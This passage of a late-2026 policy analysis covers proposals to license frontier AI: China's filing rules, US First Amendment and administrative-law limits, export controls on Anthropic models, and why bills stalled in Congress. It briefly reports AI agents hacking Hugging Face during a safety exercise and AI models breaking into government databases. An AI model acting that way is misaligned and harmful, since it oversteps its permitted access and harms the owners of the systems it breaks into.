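3. **Who decides?** Provincial officials test the model first, and the national CAC decides whether to issue a filing number. For apps that use an already filed model, the local regulator decides.
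4. **By what standard?** A published standard gives exact pass marks for 31 risks, which is more precise than anything in the American proposals. But the CAC has not published what its own testers ask, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected them to concentrate on content. The pathogen panel's criteria were vaguer, but they did address catastrophic harm.
5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** It can withhold the filing number until the company has changed its model, and can take down a service that goes ahead without one.
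6. **What happens if no answer comes?** The company has to wait, and the Measures give it no date after which it can start.

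## Whether US law allows a permission requirement

Congress could probably require permission for frontier training runs and releases, but a president acting without a new law would have much weaker legal authority to do so. The least settled question is whether a model counts as speech. If it does, the First Amendment would limit how officials could refuse permission. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or an AI model is speech.

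### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks communication before it happens. American courts distrust such orders more than punishment afterwards, partly because the public never sees what officials held back. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a test from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

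The government rarely passes this test. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

Licensing is a milder kind of prior restraint, because the applicant may get permission. The best-known case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. From this and similar cases, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw four requirements for licensing speech:

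- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

Their paper, now titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examines whether approval rules for AI would survive a legal challenge. MIRI, which supervised the project, calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

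### Whether a model is speech

Courts considered whether code is speech in the 1990s, when the government controlled strong encryption much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 and found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so other courts do not have to follow the decision.

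Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a narrower victory. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code does when it runs. Courts have since let the government regulate code for what it does. In 2001, for example, a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

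Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and teach, but not weights. They argue that nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one, and that weights instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and cite *Bernstein* for the view that object code has no protection. However, *Bernstein* was about source code, and the appeals court expressed no opinion on object code.

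A good argument on the other side is that people can't read the grooves of a record either, but requiring government approval of every record before its sale would clearly restrain speech. Scholars who think a model's output is speech disagree about whose speech it is. In a survey of the debate, Salib cites arguments that it could belong to the model or to its programmers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model. If they are right, blocking a model takes away a tool for speaking, even if its weights are only numbers.

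But a record only plays what the artist recorded, while the same weights can be used to write a poem or break into a computer. A court could therefore give weights some protection and still uphold a rule about what a model can do, as in the DVD case.

### Training, publishing and selling access

Courts generally examine a rule more strictly when it targets particular content. The government must then show that the rule serves a compelling aim and restricts little more than necessary, and it usually loses. For other rules, the government must show that the rule substantially serves an important aim.

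Mark and Scher consider approval requirements for training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access to it on the developer's own computers. They analyse the last two together, but courts might well treat each of the three differently.

A permit for training is probably the easiest to defend. Training communicates nothing to the public, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies regardless of what the model later outputs. The developer would need the permit only to do a large run, and could still publish its training method without permission. The legal risk would rise if officials refused a run because they disliked the opinions in its training data.

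Publishing weights is closest to what Bernstein wanted to do. Researchers share weights so that others can study and build on them, which makes the developer's speech claim strongest here. But the government also has its best reason to check first, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

Selling access looks more like running a service, which governments routinely regulate. But a company that sells access can filter answers, vet customers and withdraw the model. If one of those measures would contain the danger, a court might ask why officials blocked the release completely. Customers might sue too, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

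Tests before release can make a permission requirement harder to defend, depending on what they measure. A court might apply the stricter standard to a test of whether a model explains how to make nerve gas, because that test is about what the model writes, while a test of whether it can break into a network is mostly about conduct. China's filing rules, which count incitement to subversion against a chatbot, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

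In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, divides the process differently, describing possible licences for hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft might need a hardware licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI might need one licence to develop a model and another to release it. Alternatively, a single deployment licence could depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

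Separate licences have a legal advantage that Smith does not discuss. If a court struck down the deployment licence, the security rules for chips and training could survive. If those rules were instead part of a single deployment licence, the same ruling might strike down all of them. The hardware licence would be the most likely of the three to survive, since owning chips is not a form of speech.

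### The designs that Mark and Scher think would survive

Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules would probably survive even if models are speech, provided the law includes the four safeguards. They consider a complete moratorium legally riskier because it offers no route to approval. The same objection would apply to the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Mark and Scher are also more doubtful about classifying AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop scientists from publishing dangerous findings. Since academic papers are plainly speech, the government would have to pass the Pentagon Papers test each time it went to court to stop one. Mark and Scher advise against blanket research bans and would limit secrecy to findings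 that pose a direct and immediate threat.

The paper's weakest claim is that procedural safeguards would make an approval rule constitutional even if models are speech. One of the four safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. But approval rules, as the paper describes them, require the developer to demonstrate safety, as does Belfield's proposal. To refuse a protected model, an agency would have to show that the model was dangerous, not just that the safety case was unpersuasive. That is much harder when nobody has trained the model yet.

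Mark and Scher fall back on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove an attack was imminent, so they infer that it could also restrict models over speculative future harms. But those organisations were already violent, and the ban covered help given to them. A developer that publishes a model offers it to everyone and may never have dealt with a terrorist. The government would have a better case against a model that had already carried out real attacks, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face.

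### What Congress has to spell out

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political significance.

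Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly raise such a question. NIST can write voluntary technical standards but not enforce them, and the FDA can regulate AI in medical devices but not the training of a general-purpose model. Congress would not have to specify every detail, but the law should clearly state that the agency may refuse permission for a training run or a release.

Courts also review individual agency decisions more closely than they used to. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that requirement, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

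If a law required permission for "general-purpose" models, and a developer sued because an agency refused to let it release a coding model, a judge would decide independently whether the model was general-purpose. If the developer also disputed the agency's finding that tests showed a serious danger, the judge would normally ask only whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained its conclusion sensibly. Congress could reduce the uncertainty about what counts as general-purpose by defining the term itself or by expressly letting the agency define it within limits.

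The agency's rules could take a long time to issue. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Together these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A compute threshold could be twice as high as it should be by the time it takes effect, based on MIRI's estimate of how fast training methods improve.

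The government would also need approval to collect information from ten or more developers. The paper says approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps it lists add up to 268 days when the budget office's review is included.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this procedure. That would help an agency keep up with AI, and Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator. But public comments also give an agency evidence and expose mistakes before a court does. A sensible compromise would be to let the agency adjust thresholds quickly within limits set by Congress, but require the full procedure for new kinds of duties.

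### What an applicant is owed

The Constitution also requires due process, or fair procedure, before the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to. This normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden that extra safeguards would place on the government.

A company applying for its first training permit has a fairly weak claim, because it only hopes to get one. The claim is much stronger if the company already holds a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire a permanent entitlement.

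In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing. That case is a reasonable comparison for a dangerous model already in public use, but a weaker one for a model still secured in the developer's data centre.

Developers might also claim compensation if they had to hand over trade secrets. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, for example, would let the Energy Department demand code and weights. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, courts might protect trade secrets from the government in some circumstances, but they have given little guidance on which rules would go too far.

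### Existing powers

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation. It added that existing laws might achieve some of the same goals, and listed the Defense Production Act and export regulations among the most promising.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government secure supplies for national defence. It lets the president prioritise government orders, prevent the hoarding of scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden used it to make companies report large training runs. Mark and Scher think it might also support ordering cloud providers to prioritise customers the government has vetted. But the Act is a poor basis for forbidding a model's release, because it is meant to increase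 supply and because model weights are not really scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

Export control law can stop some releases, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but it covers only foreign access. It generally exempts software that is freely available to the public, so it is least useful for open-weight models. It also does not cover training a model inside the United States, unless foreign staff or customers gain access to controlled technology.

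The legal basis is uncertain even for foreign users. An early Lawfare analysis found it "at least facially plausible". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented, because earlier letters of this kind typically restricted dealings with particular parties, such as Chinese buyers of chips.

Harvard Law Review raises the narrower objection that the rules cover technology released to a foreigner, while a user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but never its weights. The letter restricted the models themselves, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its published control list, so that other developers would at least have known what it was controlling.

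### The court cases of 2026

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the controls on 23 June. It used Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law and other statutes.

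The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case has been reported as of early December 2026. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn. Legion could reply that the department might send another letter, and that a short shutdown will always end before a court can rule. If that argument fails, officials could repeatedly impose brief controls without a judge deciding whether they are legal.

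Two other rulings, neither about export controls, give some idea of how judges might approach such a case. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk as illegal punishment for criticising the government. Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

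In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington later ruled that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. A developer could therefore win with good evidence of retaliation, but it could not count on judges to question a national security claim.

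### Making a scheme easier to defend

Narrow criteria would do the most to make a permission requirement legally defensible. A law that lets officials refuse a model because it substantially helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids has a clear purpose and leaves most speech alone. New York's test of "general fitness" would be much harder to defend, because an official could use it to punish a company for its opinions.

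The law also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. Under several proposals, including the Center for AI Policy's 2024 statute, a developer who hasn't received an answer would have to keep waiting. If weights are speech, a court might not accept that. Approving every application the agency hasn't decided by the deadline would be dangerous, so the law could require the agency to ask a judge for more time and explain why it needs it.

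Written reasons would let a developer fix the problem or challenge the decision, and would help an honest agency show that it was not retaliating. Even if some of the evidence had to stay secret, the agency could give the developer a summary of what its tests found.

Finally, a developer should be able to get a court ruling within weeks. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent a quick ruling. The law could keep a dangerous model offline during the case but make the restriction expire unless the government defended it in court by a fixed date. It should also let the court finish the case even if officials lift the restriction. Otherwise, they could avoid a ruling by withdrawing one order and issuing another.

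## Why most proposals stalled

Congress has not held a recorded floor vote on any proposal for government approval of frontier AI. California's legislature passed a weaker bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The proposals probably stalled because of the president's opposition, a dispute over state laws, and the appeal of easier alternatives. Politicians have mostly blamed competition with China, a crowded calendar, or exaggerated fears, but there is less evidence for those explanations.

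### Where each one stopped

| Proposal | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | A short outline | The senators never turned it into a licensing bill |
| New York licensing bill, October 2023 | Committee | It never reached a floor vote |
| California's SB 1047, February 2024 | Passed both houses | The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
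| Center for AI Policy's model statute, April 2024 | A published draft | It had no sponsor in Congress |
| Romney bill, December 2024 | Introduction | That Congress ended about two weeks later |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, September 2025 | Introduction | Senate leaders have not scheduled a vote |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill, June 2026 draft | Introduction | It lacked support, partly because it would override state laws |
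| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | No published text | The senators disagreed about its contents |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | The Senate floor | Senator Cruz objected on 29 September |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Introduction | It has little chance in the current Congress |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | An outline | Nobody has drafted the bill yet |

SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. The California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. After the governor vetoed the bill, supporters would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly to override the veto, six more than the bill had received.

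Warner's bill reached the Senate floor through a request for unanimous consent, which would have passed it immediately but which any one senator could block. The bill did not yet have a number, Roll Call reports. Because a single objection was enough, Cruz's objection shows little about how the Senate would have voted. Warner said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress could stand still, but that does not show that 60 senators would have supported his bill.

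Cruz objected that the bill would give the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily.

### The reasons politicians gave

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz also spoke of a race with China when he objected to Warner's bill.

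This argument fits the Sanders–Casar bill, with its American-only pause. It fits Warner's bill less well, because a 45-day wait before release would not stop a company from training its next model. It does not explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which he justified on other grounds. China has its own approval rule for public chatbots, and the Trump administration, which often cites the race with China, was willing to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Politicians may sincerely fear losing ground, but they have not applied the argument consistently.

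Some politicians doubted the danger itself. Roll Call reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated.

Many other Republicans disagreed. Asked about frontier models, Senate Majority Leader Thune said, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to take the lead in writing rules. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety. Newsom's veto message did not dismiss the danger either. Doubt about the risk therefore cannot explain most of the failures, but it mattered a lot in 2026 because the doubters included the Speaker, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and the president, who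 can veto those that pass.

Lack of time was a more practical excuse. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight schedule when he said he did not expect a vote on AI. By 16 September the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The Romney bill ran out of time because its sponsors introduced it just before Congress ended and Romney retired. But they had published their framework eight months earlier, and the other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, where any of them could have revived the bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has had more than a year to advance.

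Leaders also choose how to use the time they have. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the next recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. The House session had produced no AI safety law by the midterms.

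In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) trace part of the delay to 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They argue that this was a serious mistake, and it may have wasted a good opportunity. But Blumenthal and Hawley discussed licensing at public hearings the same year and still did not produce a licensing bill, so openness alone would probably not have been enough.

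### Lobbying

The clearest evidence of organised opposition comes from SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. OpenAI argued that regulation of frontier models should be left to Congress. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

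This campaign probably helped weaken the bill, but the legislature still passed it. Nobody outside the governor's office can tell how much the campaign influenced the veto. Newsom's published objection to selecting models by size probably does not fully explain the veto, since he later accepted the same compute threshold in SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic endorsed before he signed it.

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly.

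Those sums show that some of the industry cared a great deal about the outcome, but not which bills it stopped. Lobbying is a particularly weak explanation for the fate of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, because OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly called for licensing shortly before the two senators published it. Lobbying better explains what happened in 2026, though by then OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release.

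Safety groups also lobbied against bills they considered too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The group's president, Brad Carson, said overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake".

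### A president opposed to new rules

The Trump administration ended the reporting duty for large training runs almost immediately after taking office in January 2025. Trump was also likely to veto any bill with compulsory rules. This is a good explanation for the lack of progress since then, especially in the House, where Speaker Johnson sided with him.

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or 2024, even though President Biden took the risks seriously enough to issue an executive order on them. His party controlled the Senate, but Republicans held the House. Proposals also stalled in New York and California, where Democrats held the governor's office and both houses of the legislature.

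The administration's informal controls may have made a new law seem less urgent to some Republicans. A senator who believes the president can already stop a dangerous model may not think a new agency is worth fighting for. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted "a little more process around it".

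### Easier laws and voluntary promises

State legislators agreed more easily on transparency requirements than on pre-approval, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show. A company can usually publish a safety framework without delaying a product, and a state can enforce a publication requirement without hiring a large team of model testers.

This explains the outcome in the states fairly well, but not the outcome in Congress, which has passed neither a licensing law nor a transparency law for frontier developers. Many of the duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft came from the state laws, but the draft still stalled.

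Voluntary promises may have been an easier substitute for legislation in Washington. On the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, Johnson praised the companies' new accord for its "robust internal controls" but did not commit to any legislation, Roll Call reports. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of their value.

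### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, became the main obstacle to a bipartisan bill in 2026. Many Republicans want one national standard in place of state rules, but many Democrats and safety groups refuse to give up state laws for a federal law that might be weaker.

The dispute began well before the current bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to discourage such laws through an executive order. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband funding and called for a federal law that would override state rules.

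An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their laws in 2026. Each new state law gave companies another reason to want a national standard, but it also meant Democrats would give up more by accepting a weak one.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft shows how hard compromise is. It would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on using them. Trahan's office said that the main protections in the California, New York and Illinois laws would become federal law, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft for addressing loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for the powers states would lose. Democrats were also divided, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within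 days of its publication, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

The Senate talks had the same problem, since the draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would also override state laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a further dispute over how far the bill should go. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one idea was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That is much weaker than a licence, but the senators could not agree even on a bill of that kind. By late September, Cruz said he was frustrated that the committee would have to wait until after the election to vote on a bill (Everett and Gold).

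Preemption is therefore a good explanation for why the bipartisan federal bills of 2026 stalled. It does not explain why the state bills failed, and it was a much less prominent issue when the first federal proposals appeared in 2023.

### What voters wanted

The public favoured regulation much more than Congress did. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

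These answers do not show that people support licensing. The AP-NORC question was about the speed of AI development, and someone could answer "too fast" because of jobs, deepfakes or weapons. "Safety guardrails" could mean anything from a published report to the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. A more informative poll would ask whether the government should be able to refuse a training run even if this delayed a useful medical tool, and it would probably show less agreement.

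Voters also had several complaints about AI. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That figure combines fear of dangerous models with anger about electricity bills, and a politician can respond to anger about bills without regulating models. Schumer did so two days after the election, when he named protecting consumers from higher energy costs as a priority.

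Until then, few members of Congress had reason to think they would lose their seats over inaction on AI. A broad majority of voters also cannot force a House vote on a bill the Speaker opposes, or stop one senator from objecting to a request for unanimous consent.

### What changed in 2026

In 2023 senators were discussing licences for models that did not yet exist. They had a real example after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026.

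Incidents also made the danger easier to explain. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and by late September reports of AI models breaking into government databases were becoming more common, according to Roll Call. Company leaders were publicly giving warnings and asking for rules, which weakened the old argument that regulation would be an attack on the industry. But the companies wanted different rules, and none was asking for the agency Altman had described.

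This had some effect on Congress, but a limited one. In September a Republican majority leader was negotiating a bill that included a power to block unsafe models, and Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on proposals by Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley. More senators accepted that there was a problem, but they split their support among many bills.

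Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Technology shares fell sharply two days later, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted the industry's huge investments would pay off, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

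### Congress in early December 2026

Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar could still reach an agreement before then, but Democrats have less reason to accept a weak bill in December because they will control the agenda in January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party sees the rapid growth of AI as a reason to act next year.

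Its plans so far are mostly about testing and liability. According to Claims Journal, Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and wants to clarify when companies are responsible for harm their systems cause. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, hopes to chair the House Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations" that also support innovation.

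In the Senate, Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could turn her audit framework into a bill. Her staff had not settled on penalties when she released it, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator John Hickenlooper has compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and airplanes. In a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader, Hickenlooper asks for a plan on the first day that includes outside evaluation and clear rules for companies. He also suggests considering a ban on AI that improves itself and a special Senate committee on AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He does not ask for a licence in the letter, although his comparison with aircraft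 could support one.

The same letter estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate, including at least eleven Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light rules over strict ones.

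Democrats have two possible ways around the president. They could attach AI rules to one of the bills Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto. A short testing requirement would fit into such a bill much more easily than a new licensing agency. The second possibility is that a serious incident could win over enough Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build that support, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected.

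Even without a new law, control of the committees will let Democrats subpoena documents and witnesses from January. In October, as members of the minority, Lofgren and other House Democrats could only ask five leading companies to report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. Casar wants the companies' executives to testify under oath.
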